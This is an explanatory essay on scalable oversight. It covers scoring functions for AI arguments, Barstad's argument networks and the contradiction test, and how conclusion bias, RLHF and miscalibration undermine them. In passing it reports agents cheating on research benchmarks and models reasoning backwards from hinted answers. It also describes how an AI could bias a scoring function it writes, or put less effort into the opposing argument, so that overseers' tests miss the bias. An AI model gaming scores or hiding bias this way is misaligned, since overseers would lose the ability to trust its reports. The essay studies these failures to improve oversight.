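# Scoring functions that reward arguments for a preferred conclusion, and why they fail as oversight of AI

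## Scoring arguments as a way to oversee AI

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot reliably check themselves. In one family of proposals, overseers ask an AI to argue for its answers and apply a scoring function, a procedure that gives each argument a number meant to show how far people can trust it. They then act on the answers whose arguments score well. The rationale is that someone who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell whether each step in the argument for it holds, just as a student can follow a proof they could not have found.

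If a scoring function rewards arguments for reaching a conclusion that somebody favours, a high score is evidence of what that person wanted, not of whether the claim is true. Tor Økland Barstad, a writer on AI alignment, raised this problem while setting out his own scheme for scoring arguments, which he calls argument networks.

### Outsourcing research to AI

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes handing a growing share of this research to AI agents as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligent systems. But the people handing over the work may not be able to judge the results.

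John Wentworth, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), compares people who would hand alignment research to an AI to the client in a comedy sketch who orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The client knows too little to see that the order makes no sense or to tell a competent expert from a confident fraud. Worse, Wentworth argues, the client does not notice afterwards that the work is bad, so trial and error cannot help. A reviewer, in a review published with the essay, answers that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, since otherwise someone who had solved alignment could persuade people no better than someone who had not. The reviewer grants that an AI might learn to explain itself well on familiar questions and still fail to do so on alignment, where its users cannot test it. Scoring arguments depends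 on understanding being easier than inventing for single steps of reasoning, even where that fails for whole answers.

By 2026, researchers had begun outsourcing selected alignment problems to AI. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supplies the training examples for a stronger one. Success was scored from 0, where the strong model does no better than the weak one, to 1, where it does as well as it can. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, but their best method brought no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set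 similar agents to work on ten measurable faults, including deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks. Human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten, and on all seven the agents' best method closed more of the gap to a perfect safety score than the best human idea did. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

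Both teams picked problems on which an automatic measurement settles whether a method works. Even there, Chen and colleagues threw out 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, which included resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Much of alignment research has no such measurement. Bowkis and colleagues describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is deciding how much an experiment on a test model reveals about whether the next model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Similarly, Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is fairly hopeful about research that experiments can confirm or refute, but much less hopeful about conceptual work, where people reach a view by thinking and arguing and never find out whether they were right. A trustworthy score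 for arguments would be most useful for this conceptual work.

### Scoring functions already in use

Developers already train models with scoring functions, though these mostly score whole answers. In one common method, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. The first model then learns to produce answers with a high predicted rating. In another, a language model acts as an AI judge and rates the answers itself. In both methods, the scored text often includes reasoning, and training pushes the model towards whatever raises the score.

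*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the effect of this pressure on tasks where nobody can check the answers directly. The experimenters trained models against AI judges that do not reason at length before grading, and had a separate gold-standard judge grade the results. As training went on, scores from the training judge kept rising while scores from the gold-standard judge started to fall. Bowkis and colleagues expect something similar in AI-written research, where training on human approval would leave mistakes concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A scoring function for arguments would have to remain reliable when an AI system is searching for arguments that score highly.

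### Argument networks

Barstad's scheme is an attempt at such a function for future systems with superhuman abilities, and nobody has built it. He published it on the forum LessWrong as *Alignment with argument-networks and assessment-predictions* on 13 December 2022, according to the listing beside Williams's *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (5th Dec − 11th Dec 22′)* (2022).

The AI begins by breaking its argument into nodes. A node holds either an assumption, which a reviewer can accept or reject, or one step of reasoning, which lists the assumptions it uses, states a conclusion and explains why the conclusion follows. The conclusion of one node can serve as an assumption in another, and these links turn the nodes into a network. Anyone who accepts every node has accepted the whole argument. Barstad's own illustration includes one node from a proof that there is always a larger prime number.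 The full proof, which goes back to Euclid, fits into five. Take any prime p:

| Node | Relies on | What the reviewer judges |
|---|---|---|
| A | – | Assumption: every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor. |
| B | – | Definition: N is the product of all primes up to p, plus 1. |
| C | B | Dividing N by any prime up to p leaves a remainder of 1, so none of those primes divides N. |
| D | A, B | N is above 1, so some prime q divides N. |
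| E | C, D | The prime q divides N and no prime up to p does, so q is larger than p. |

Reviewers judge each node by itself. The person reviewing E takes the conclusions of C and D as given and decides only whether E follows from them. Barstad would prefer that reviewers not even know what the larger argument is about. Judging one step at a time makes some mistakes easier to see. A popular shortcut in this proof goes straight from C to the claim that N is itself prime, which is false when p = 13, because N is then 30,031, or 59 times 509. Someone reading the whole proof may accept the shortcut because the theorem is true anyway, but a reviewer judging only that step has to ask whether it follows.

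Real networks would be far larger, and Barstad thinks a careful review of one small step might take a person 30 to 60 minutes. People would therefore review a small fraction of the nodes, or none. Instead, prediction systems would estimate how a particular reviewer would answer on seeing a node, and with how much confidence. Barstad's other reason for using these systems is his worry that a superhuman system could manipulate people who read its output. He would hide the contents of the nodes from the operators by default. The prediction systems would also predict answers to meta-questions, which concern the form of a step, such as whether its wording is clear or whether it lists every assumption it relies on.

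The scoring function combines these predictions. Barstad gives no finished algorithm, but he names several factors that should affect the score. The first is predicted agreement, especially among reviewers who are hard to fool, meaning those who are hard to convince of claims that contradict one another. If fewer than 0.1% of them would reject a typical node but 1% would reject this one, the node is suspect even though nearly all of them would accept it. Unclear terms and very long chains of reasoning should lower an argument's score, while separate routes to the same conclusion should raise it.

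He also sketches a way to evaluate the whole network from its nodes. The function assigns each node a probability of being correct. A simulation then repeatedly draws a random set of correct nodes according to those probabilities and checks whether the conclusion still follows from them. If the five nodes above were each 99% likely to be correct, with independent errors, the conclusion would follow in 0.99⁵, or about 95%, of the draws. With 500 such nodes, all of them necessary, it would follow in fewer than 1%, and each node would have to be 99.99% likely to be correct to bring that back to 95%.

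A second route to the conclusion helps a lot if it is independent of the first, because two independent routes that each fail in 5% of draws both fail in only 0.25%. It hardly helps if it repeats the same steps in other words, so the scoring function would have to estimate how correlated the errors of different nodes are. Barstad leaves this to "various methods and heuristics". This looks like a weak spot, because Bowkis and colleagues find that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to recombine uncertain judgements with correlated errors. The judgements in an argument network might all come from the same few prediction systems, so their errors could be correlated too.

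### Wiggle room, reach and the contradiction test

Barstad accepts that people make systematic, predictable errors, and a score based on human agreement inherits them. He wants to test the scoring function without anyone needing to know the right answers. The operators ask the AI for the highest-scoring argument it can make for a claim X, and then for the highest-scoring one it can make for not-X. Since X and not-X cannot both be true, if both arguments score high, a high score from this function is not a reliable sign of truth. Barstad calls the possibility of such pairs "wiggle room".

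M(X) is the best score that any argument for X can get, and t is the lowest score that counts as high. The scoring function has wiggle room on X when M(X) and M(not-X) are both at least t. Barstad also considers reach, the range of questions on which at least one answer can earn a high score. A yes-or-no question about X is within reach when M(X) or M(not-X) is at least t.

Suppose an AI has designed a new system and argues that the system will never hide information from its operators. The operators also ask it to argue the opposite. If the AI can build an equally high-scoring argument that the system will hide information, the operators learn that the scoring function is unreliable on this question before they switch the system on. Barstad calls this failing visibly, and he would reward AI systems for producing such pairs of opposing arguments. A high score for only one side is encouraging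 but less conclusive, because a function biased towards one conclusion would give the same result.

Low wiggle room is useful only if the scoring function can still support conclusions on the questions that matter. A function that gives every argument a zero has no wiggle room, but it supports no conclusions either. Barstad compares a useful function to rules that magicians draw up for another magician's stage act, such as using a particular ball and cup, keeping one hand behind the back and avoiding cards. Strict rules of argument would similarly limit what an arguer could do. The function might reject every ambiguous term, or accept only steps that fit a short list of templates. This would make it harder to argue for both sides, but it would also put many questions beyond what the function could handle. Barstad suspects that low wiggle room may be achievable in mathematics and computer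 science and hard to get elsewhere. That would be a serious limit for alignment research, since the judgements that most worry Bowkis and Carlsmith are the ones least like mathematics. He hopes to argue almost entirely in firm steps, for example about what a piece of code does, and to leave only a few softer steps that connect those results to the behaviour people want.

### What the scheme assumes

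The contradiction test is conclusive only when it finds a contradiction. Otherwise, the operators have to assume that the AI really looked for one. A system that aims to make people believe X could write its best argument for X and a weak one for not-X, and the scoring function would then appear sound when it is not. The scheme therefore needs an AI that tries equally hard on every request. Barstad imagines searching for the systems that earn the most points, but concedes that the search could get stuck without finding any that make an honest effort every time. He leaves open how to guarantee that effort.

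The other large assumption is that reviewers' answers can be predicted accurately. Barstad allows predictors to be imperfect and sometimes to return no prediction, but they must not be overconfident. Developers can check predictions by asking people the same questions and comparing the answers. But the most important predictions are about arguments written by a superhuman system, and Barstad is reluctant to show those arguments to anybody. He suggests testing the predictors on steps that people wrote, starting with innocuous subjects such as mathematics, and relying on a prediction only where several differently built predictors agree. Accuracy on human-written steps may not carry over to the system's arguments. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems doing research to make mistakes that are unlike human ones and that reviewers may struggle to spot. Testing a predictor only on human mistakes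 would not show how accurate it is on these.

The arguments must also break into steps that people can judge. An early critic told Barstad that the proposal fails if reviewers lack the expertise to answer the sub-questions, or do not realise that they lack it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that solutions for superintelligent systems may rest on concepts no human can follow. Barstad replies that there are usually many ways to argue for a true claim, and the AI needs to find only one that people can follow. It need not retrace how it reached the answer. To establish a theorem, for instance, it could write a theorem-proving program and argue in small steps that the program works. Barstad describes himself as cautiously optimistic and agrees that nobody should rely on the scheme working.

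## A score that depends on the conclusion

The contradiction test catches a scoring function that supports both sides of a question, but a function can also fail by supporting only one side, whatever the facts are. Conclusion bias is a scoring function's tendency to rate arguments of equal quality differently because of what they conclude. An argument's quality is how plausible its assumptions are and how strongly they support its conclusion. If s(q, c) is the score of an argument with quality q and conclusion c, the function is biased towards X when s(q, X) is higher than s(q, not-X) for the same q. Conclusion bias differs from miscalibration, in which scores don't match how often the claims that receive them are true.

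Suppose a company will earn a lot of money if it releases a new AI model. It has another AI system write arguments about whether the model is safe, and a scoring function rates them. One argument is that the previous version passed its safety tests and the new model is similar, so the new model is safe. If the previous version had failed, someone could argue that the new model is similar and therefore unsafe. Both arguments depend on the same doubtful step from the old version to the new one. A scoring function that accepts this step only when the conclusion is "safe" has conclusion bias.

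The company may have good reason to demand more evidence before releasing a model than before holding one back, because a wrong release could do more harm. But it can apply that stricter standard when it decides how to act on the scores, so the scores don't need to depend on which answer it prefers.

### What a high score is worth

The argument against relying on a biased function has two premises and a conclusion:

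1. A high score is evidence for a claim only if it is likelier when the claim is true than when the claim is false.
2. Conclusion bias makes a high score for the favoured claim likelier whether or not the claim is true.
3. So conclusion bias weakens a high score as evidence for the favoured claim.

The first premise is what evidence means in probability theory. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a high score if the claim is true divided by the chance of one if it is false. To apply Bayes' rule, an overseer multiplies the odds they gave the claim beforehand by this ratio. If the overseers of the release initially think "safe" and "not safe" are equally likely, their starting odds are 1 to 1. The table shows their odds after a high score for "safe" under three invented scoring functions.

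| Scoring function | High score if the model is safe | High score if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "safe" after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.89 |
| Tilted | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Fully biased | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.50 |

Suppose the company evaluates 100 models, half of them safe, and releases every one whose argument scores high. With the fair function, it releases 40 safe models and 5 unsafe ones. With the tilted function, it releases 45 safe models and 30 unsafe ones, which is 5 more safe models and 25 more unsafe ones. With the fully biased function, it releases all 100.

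The conclusion follows only if the second premise says that the bias raises the chance of a high score proportionally more for false claims than for true ones. If the bias doubled both chances, from 40% to 80% for true claims and from 5% to 10% for false ones, the likelihood ratio would stay at 8 and a high score would be as strong evidence as before. A bias usually raises the chance proportionally more for false claims, because arguments for true claims already score high most of the time under a decent function and have little room to rise. If the fair function passed half of the arguments it would otherwise fail, the chance of a high score would rise from 80% to 90% for true claims and from 10% to 55% for false ones, which is close to the tilted function.

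Overseers who know how large the tilt is can allow for it and stop at 0.60. They cannot get back to 0.89, because the function has discarded the information they would need to tell good arguments from bad ones. They can only rely less on the score. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, find a similar response in their model of firms whose supervisors play favourites: the firms make pay less sensitive to performance. Overseers who do not know about the tilt are worse off, since they will release the model believing that it is 89% likely to be safe.

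A high score can be stronger evidence when the function is biased against the conclusion. Suppose the company's function also rates arguments that the model is *not* safe, and its bias lowers their scores. It gives a high score to 40% of these arguments when the model is unsafe and to 2% when the model is safe. The likelihood ratio is then 20, so a high score raises the probability of "not safe" from 0.5 to 0.95, compared with 0.89 for the fair function. An argument has to be unusually good to score high despite the bias, and false claims rarely have arguments that good. This works only if the bias acts as a higher bar for quality. If the function rejected half of the unwelcome arguments at random, the rates would be 40% and 5%, and the ratio would be 8, the same as the fair function's. Even with the higher bar, the biased function gives no warning about 60% of unsafe models, compared with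 20% for the fair one.

### Writing the conclusion first

In his essay *The Bottom Line* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, described the corresponding fault in an arguer. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp or a shiny surface suggest which box it is, but none is conclusive. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more. The owner of box B pays more, so the arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that point to B and leaves out any that point to A. Someone who is merely curious lists all the signs first, then works out from them that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond.

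Different signs would have changed the curious person's last line but not the arguer's. The arguer's conclusion is therefore evidence of which owner paid more, and no argument added above it afterwards can make it better evidence of which box holds the diamond. Yudkowsky allows that the payment and the diamond's location may be connected, for example if owners with a good case are more willing to hire an advocate.

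In practice people are often somewhere in between. A commenter on *The Bottom Line* imagines someone who pencils in 65 where an unbiased analysis would give 45, and who settles on 55 after going through the arguments. The arguments changed the answer, but it still depends partly on where the person wanted to end up.

Conclusion bias is a fault in whatever evaluates the arguments, unlike the bias of Yudkowsky's arguer. A fair evaluator can still learn from a hired arguer. If box B contains the diamond, there will usually be more and better signs to point to, so the best case for B will be stronger than the best case for A. Barstad's scheme depends on this difference. With a biased scoring function, a weak case for the favoured box can score as well as a strong one, so the operators learn little from comparing the two cases.

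### What training does

During training, an AI can often choose its own conclusion. If arguments for "safe" score higher than equally good arguments for "not safe", an AI that learns to maximise its score will conclude "safe" first and find an argument afterwards.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method that uses reward models. The paper defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, but its main theorem applies to any feature of an answer, including the conclusion "safe". The theorem assumes that training increases reward while keeping the AI close to how it was before. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favors high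 reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Answers with a given feature become more common exactly when e^(βr) is higher on average for them than for the other answers.

A mild preference among raters can have a large effect in this model. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good safety reports that differ only in their conclusion, and 60% of the time they choose the one that concludes "safe". Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. A reward model fitted to these choices would give "safe" reports an extra reward of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of a "safe" report by 1.5 to the power β. An AI that concluded "safe" about some dangerous model 20% of the time before training would do so 65% of the time at β = 5 and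 94% of the time at β = 10.

Choosing among finished answers has a similar effect. Developers sometimes have an AI write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. If every "safe" report outscores every "not safe" report, they will keep a "safe" report whenever the AI writes one. An AI that writes "safe" 20% of the time has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

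Shapira and colleagues also point out that reweighting cannot bring out a conclusion the AI never reaches, so an AI that is already confident of the right answer changes little. But a function that treats both conclusions equally on average may still be unsafe to train against, because the highest rewards count for more as β grows, and a few "safe" arguments with extreme scores can outweigh all the rest. In the paper's computational experiments, reward gaps favouring agreement were common and shifted the AI's behaviour in every configuration tested.

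Language models can argue backwards from a conclusion. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In some cases the model performed the steps it wrote down. In others it started from an answer a person had hinted at and worked backwards to find steps that led there. It did this because of a hint in the question, without being rewarded for a particular conclusion. But a model that can fit its reasoning to a hint could presumably also learn to fit it to whatever conclusion scores well.

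### Yes men

Economists have studied a similar incentive in firms. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm judges their performance subjectively, and that this incentive comes from the firm's need to make them work.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, explains the mechanism using a boss who wants to know some number X, such as the best value for a design parameter. A worker can study the problem and produce an estimate S, which gets more accurate the harder the worker tries. The boss has a less accurate estimate, B. If nobody will ever find out the true value of X, the boss can reward effort only by paying the worker more the closer S comes to B. This works as long as the worker can't find out about B, because both estimates track X, so a more careful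 study tends to land closer to B. If the worker can find out about B, studying the boss raises the worker's pay at least as much as studying the problem, but does nothing to improve the boss's knowledge of X.

For example, suppose the worker's study points to 40 and a colleague hints that the boss has 60 in mind. If the hint predicts B as well as the study does, reporting 50 earns the most on average. If the worker knows that B is 60, reporting 60 earns the most, and the boss gets their own opinion back, presented as an independent finding.

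The boss in this model has no favourite answer and wants to know X. Workers conform because the boss can compare their answers only with the boss's own opinion. Overseers of a superhuman AI would be in much the same position on questions they cannot check, even if they had no stake in the answer. In the release example the company does have a stake, which gives the AI another reason to conform. Prendergast finds that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest. An overseer could similarly decide not to train an AI on scores for a certain kind of argument, but would then get less useful work from it.

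Hanson thinks the model misses something about real yes men. In the model, a boss should hide B for as long as possible, because revealing it removes the worker's reason to study the problem, but real bosses with yes men usually make their opinions clear. He suggests that these bosses may be showing dominance, or that their own superiors may judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. The company in the release example would also find it hard to hide its preference, because an AI would learn from ordinary training text that companies generally want to release their products.

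*Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations* (Rusinowska and Vergopoulos, 2016) models a manager who announces her opinion before the worker reports his. She prefers workers who agree with her and exaggerates their performance when she reports it to the firm. The firm also observes the work itself, though imprecisely, and cuts her pay if her report strays too far from what it observed. The worker's best strategy is to report a weighted average of his own opinion and hers. Her opinion gets more weight the more her report affects his pay, and less weight the more heavily the firm penalises exaggeration. On a scale from 0 to 1, a worker who believes 0.2 and whose manager believes 0.8 will report 0.5 if the weights are equal, and 0.65 if hers is three times as large. The further his report is from his own opinion, the less effort he puts into his work. The firm's penalty matters for AI oversight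 because it depends on an observation that the manager does not control. Independent tests of the new model could provide a similar check on the release decision.

Even without such a check, subjective evaluation may not make conformity inevitable. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied to Prendergast that an optimally designed contract can get a worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. It is less clear that overseers could design such a contract for an AI whose abilities and options they do not fully understand.

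### Why a biased function passes the contradiction test

The fully biased function gives a high score to every argument for "safe" and, if it is equally biased against the opposite conclusion, a low score to every argument for "not safe". No AI can then find high-scoring arguments for both conclusions. The function has no wiggle room on this question, and the question is within its reach, so it looks ideal by both of Barstad's measures.

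Adding bias can turn a failing function into a passing one. Suppose a score of at least 0.90 counts as high, and the best arguments for "safe" and "not safe" score 0.92 and 0.91. Both scores are high, so the function fails the test, as it should. If someone then subtracts 0.05 from the score of every argument for "not safe", the best of them scores 0.86 and the function passes, but its scores are no better a guide to whether the model is safe. So anyone who searches for functions with little wiggle room, or trains an AI to find them, will also select for bias unless something else rules it out.

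The test may also penalise a useful function. If the fair function in the table is equally good at rating arguments for "not safe", it will give a high score to 80% of arguments for true claims and 10% of arguments for false ones. When an AI submits one argument for each side and the scoring errors are independent, both arguments will score high on 8% of questions. The fully biased function never contradicts itself in this way, although its scores carry no information and the fair function's scores do.

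John Wentworth raised this problem in the comments on his essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, where Barstad had summarised his scheme. Wentworth, who was also the critic worried about reviewers' expertise, objected that refusing to reward contradictions is not sufficient for a function to reward truth. Barstad agreed, and called low wiggle room "necessary but not sufficient". In his replies he distinguished four properties that a scoring function might have:

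| Property | What it means | Example in the release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low wiggle room | Arguments for contradictory conclusions cannot both score high. | "Safe" and "not safe" never both score high. |
| Reliance on good human judgement | The function counts reviewers' agreement only in conditions where people tend to judge correctly. | It counts agreement about what a short piece of code does, but not about a vague analogy. |
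| Hardcoded bias | The function has a built-in preference for particular conclusions. | It adds points to any argument that ends in "safe". |
| Built-in intelligence | The function works out for itself which conclusions to favour. | It contains a capable AI that decides whether it wants the release and scores accordingly. |

Barstad wants scoring functions that rely on good human judgement. A function that does this reliably enough never to let a mistake through will have low wiggle room, since contradictory claims cannot both be correct. But a function with hardcoded bias or built-in intelligence can also have low wiggle room. He assumes that low wiggle room must come from at least one of these three sources, so he plans to rule out bias and built-in intelligence until only good judgement can explain a passed test.

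Without that further work, passing the test helps rule out functions that would have failed it, but does little to distinguish between the three sources. If the operators thought the three equally likely before the test, and a function from any of them would certainly pass, they should think them equally likely afterwards. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, as it was for the fully biased score.

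Far more sets of answers are consistent than correct. Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions have 1,024 consistent sets of answers, and only one set is entirely correct. Barstad points out that an AI allowed to write a scoring function without restrictions could make it support almost any consistent set of conclusions it chose.

Barstad's main hope is that important questions are usually related. Suppose a function favours "safe", but an AI can also build high-scoring arguments that every safe model would refuse a certain request and that this model does not refuse it. Together these imply that the model is not safe, which exposes the bias. To stay consistent, the function would have to give a low score to at least one of those arguments, and then perhaps to others that support it. To survive, the bias would have to affect the scores on many related questions, and Barstad expects that this would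 usually make the function more complicated than an unbiased one. This seems plausible for claims about what a program does, where a false answer soon contradicts something the operators can check by running the program. It is less reassuring for questions such as whether the model would behave differently after its release, where fewer of the related claims can be checked in advance and the company's preference could therefore do the most damage.

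### How the bias gets in

A scoring function can end up favouring "safe" without a rule that says so, because the evaluators whose judgements it uses can be biased. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data which found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views. Like Shapira and colleagues, it assumes that a reward model can learn raters' biases and that training then amplifies them. The paper itself studies bias caused by changes in the raters' state, which can skew a score even when the raters don't favour any conclusion.

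In an argument network, the evaluators are the reviewers whose answers the prediction systems predict. If reviewers at the company are quicker to accept a step when it supports the release, a perfectly accurate predictor will reproduce their bias. Keeping reviewers unaware of the larger argument, as Barstad prefers, should help with most steps, but whoever reviews the step that concludes "the model is safe" will still know which conclusion it supports.

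The people who design the function can also introduce bias, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose the company's engineers decide to count evidence from current tests fully and evidence from past failures at half weight, because old failures may no longer be relevant. The rule sounds reasonable and doesn't mention safety, but it favours release if most of the evidence for "safe" comes from current tests and most of the evidence against it comes from past failures. The engineers could also look at a first set of scores and then choose a threshold that the arguments for "safe" happen to clear.

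A score could also depend on the conclusion because an AI wrote the scoring function. Barstad wants AI systems to propose functions because people may not be able to write a good enough one. But he notes that an AI with no restrictions could use itself as the function and give high scores only to conclusions it favours. Less obviously, it could include a meta-question that happens to separate arguments for release from arguments against it. The AI might then choose the favoured conclusion, and the company might never learn that there was one. Barstad proposes restricting what these functions may contain. Wentworth doubted that restrictions written by people would help if those people do not understand the problem well.

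The source of a bias affects how easily the overseers can find it. They can test reviewers with pairs of arguments that share a weak step but reach different conclusions, like the two about the previous version. They can read the engineers' rules and ask which side each rule helps, though they may miss a bias if they share the engineers' preference. A function written by an AI may be too complicated to read, and an AI that deliberately biased it would have chosen a bias that the expected tests don't reveal.

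### When the preferred conclusion is true

People often prefer conclusions that are also true, and the model the company wants to release may be safe, but that doesn't make a biased score more informative. If the overseers had good reasons to think the model was 95% likely to be safe, they should still think so after a high score from the fully biased function. The score may feel like confirmation, but it adds nothing to the reasons they already had.

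Finding a bias also does not show that the preferred conclusion is false. Yudkowsky warns against using his essay as an excuse to dismiss any argument one dislikes. He notes that if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is probably still daytime. Critics of the release who learned that the company's function was biased would be wrong to conclude from this that the model is dangerous. They should return to what they believed before they saw the score and then examine the argument itself, which may be good and might have received the same high score from a fair function.

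A more careful version of the objection is that the preference could itself be evidence. *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky, focuses on how someone reached a conclusion before looking for arguments, and whether that method tends to work. Suppose the company runs internal tests before deciding whether it wants a release, and then asks to release 90% of its safe models and 45% of its unsafe ones. Its request has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should raise the probability of "safe" from 0.5 to 0.67. But the overseers can make that update as soon as the company asks. If the scoring function then gives a high score because the company wants the release, and the overseers raise their estimate again, they count the same evidence twice.

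## Preference and honest miscalibration

A scoring function can be miscalibrated without favouring any conclusion. If it gives 0.9 to arguments whose claims are true 70% of the time, overseers who trust it will release too many unsafe models, just as they would with a function that favours the conclusion "safe". Miscalibration and preference need different remedies, and recalibrating the scores can make them look sound while leaving a preference in place.

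### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what actually happens. For Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events they give a 30% chance do occur in the long run. Overseers can check a scoring function in the same way on questions where they later learn the answer. They group the arguments by score and count how many of the claims were true. This invented record comes from an overconfident function:

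| Score | Arguments | Claims that were true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 50 | 25% |

Every score is too high, but claims with higher scores are still more likely to be true. A simple model of this honest kind of error is

score = f(quality),

where f is increasing, so a better argument always gets a higher score. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and claims whose arguments have quality 0.7 are true 70% of the time. The function in the table then turns a quality of 0.70 into a score of 0.9, and a quality of 0.25 into 0.3. Overseers can undo this by reading 0.9 as 0.70, 0.7 as 0.55 and so on, which is known as recalibration. It changes the numbers but not their order. An overseer who only wanted the best of several arguments would have picked the right one even before recalibrating.

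### Adding a preference

A biased function adds something that has nothing to do with quality:

score = f(quality) + b × w.

Here w is how much someone wants the conclusion, and b is how strongly that affects the score. Suppose that f leaves quality unchanged, w is 1 for "safe" and 0 for "not safe", and b is 0.3. An argument for "safe" with a quality of 0.5 then scores 0.8, which is higher than the 0.7 scored by a better argument for "not safe" with a quality of 0.7.

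Suppose the overseers notice that scores run high and recalibrate as before, with one correction for all arguments. A score of 0.8 can come from a "safe" argument of quality 0.5 or a "not safe" argument of quality 0.8. If the two are equally common, 65% of the claims are true, so the correction turns 0.8 into 0.65. Similarly, a score of 0.7 mixes qualities of 0.4 and 0.7 and becomes 0.55. The "safe" argument of quality 0.5 therefore still scores higher than the "not safe" argument of quality 0.7, by 0.65 to 0.55.

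No other single correction can repair this. One that keeps higher scores higher cannot change the order. One that ranks a score of 0.7 above a score of 0.8 would fix this pair, but it would also rank a "safe" argument of quality 0.4 above a "safe" argument of quality 0.5. Any single correction must also treat a "safe" argument of quality 0.5 and a "not safe" argument of quality 0.8 alike, because both have the same score.

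The corrected function is calibrated, since 65% of the claims it scores at 0.65 are true. But at that score, only 50% of the "safe" claims are true, compared with 80% of the "not safe" claims. A calibration table that combines the two conclusions would show perfect calibration despite this gap.

### Calibrated judges with biases

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proves a general version of this point for AI judges that compare two answers and estimate how likely people are to prefer the first. For a judge that always outputs 50%, the most extreme case the proof covers is one where people always prefer the first answer in half of the comparisons and the second in the other half. The judge is then perfectly calibrated overall but wrong by 50 percentage points in each half.

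Real judges can also be well calibrated and still have large biases. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They added cues that should not affect a verdict, such as a sentence claiming that most people prefer the worse answer. They counted how many verdicts changed and subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again.

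Two of the best-calibrated models, D1 and Perplexity Decider, had an average gap of only 7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on a set of varied user questions. Yet a claim of majority support changed 26 in 100 of Perplexity Decider's verdicts beyond chance. An invented citation attached to the better answer changed 38 in 100 verdicts for Perplexity Decider and 30 in 100 for D1, mostly turning verdicts against that answer. Solar Decide was 90% sure on average and right only 67% of the time, but it showed a clear bias in only three of twelve tests, the fewest of the eight models. Its verdicts were inconsistent enough that the tests may have missed other biases.

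The calibration figures come from prompts without these cues, so the experiment shows that a good record on ordinary cases is little protection against irrelevant influences. It does not show that calibrated judges favour particular answers, because the cues are not preferences for a conclusion, and distrusting an invented citation may even be good judgement. Across the eight models, those with less accurate probabilities were not consistently more biased.

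### Correcting each side separately

Overseers can do better by keeping a separate record for each conclusion. In the example, they would find that "safe" scores are 0.3 too high and "not safe" scores are right. Subtracting 0.3 from the "safe" scores gives 0.5 and 0.7, so the better argument scores higher.

Correcting the scores works only if the overseers know which conclusion someone favours and have enough checked outcomes for both conclusions. The function must also distinguish good arguments from bad ones on each side. If scores are capped at 1, every "safe" argument with a quality of 0.7 or more scores exactly 1, and no correction can recover the differences between them.

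*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* tests a method of this kind, CaLLM, which searches for groups of comparisons on which a judge's confidence is systematically wrong and corrects each group separately. The experiments used five datasets of comparisons and three known biases: favouring answers for their position, for their length, or for coming from the judge's own model family. One dataset did not record which models wrote the answers, so there were 14 combinations of dataset and bias to test. In all 14, correcting by group left smaller errors than fitting a single correction to all the comparisons. Giving the method each comparison's group reduced the errors further, by about a third on average for length.

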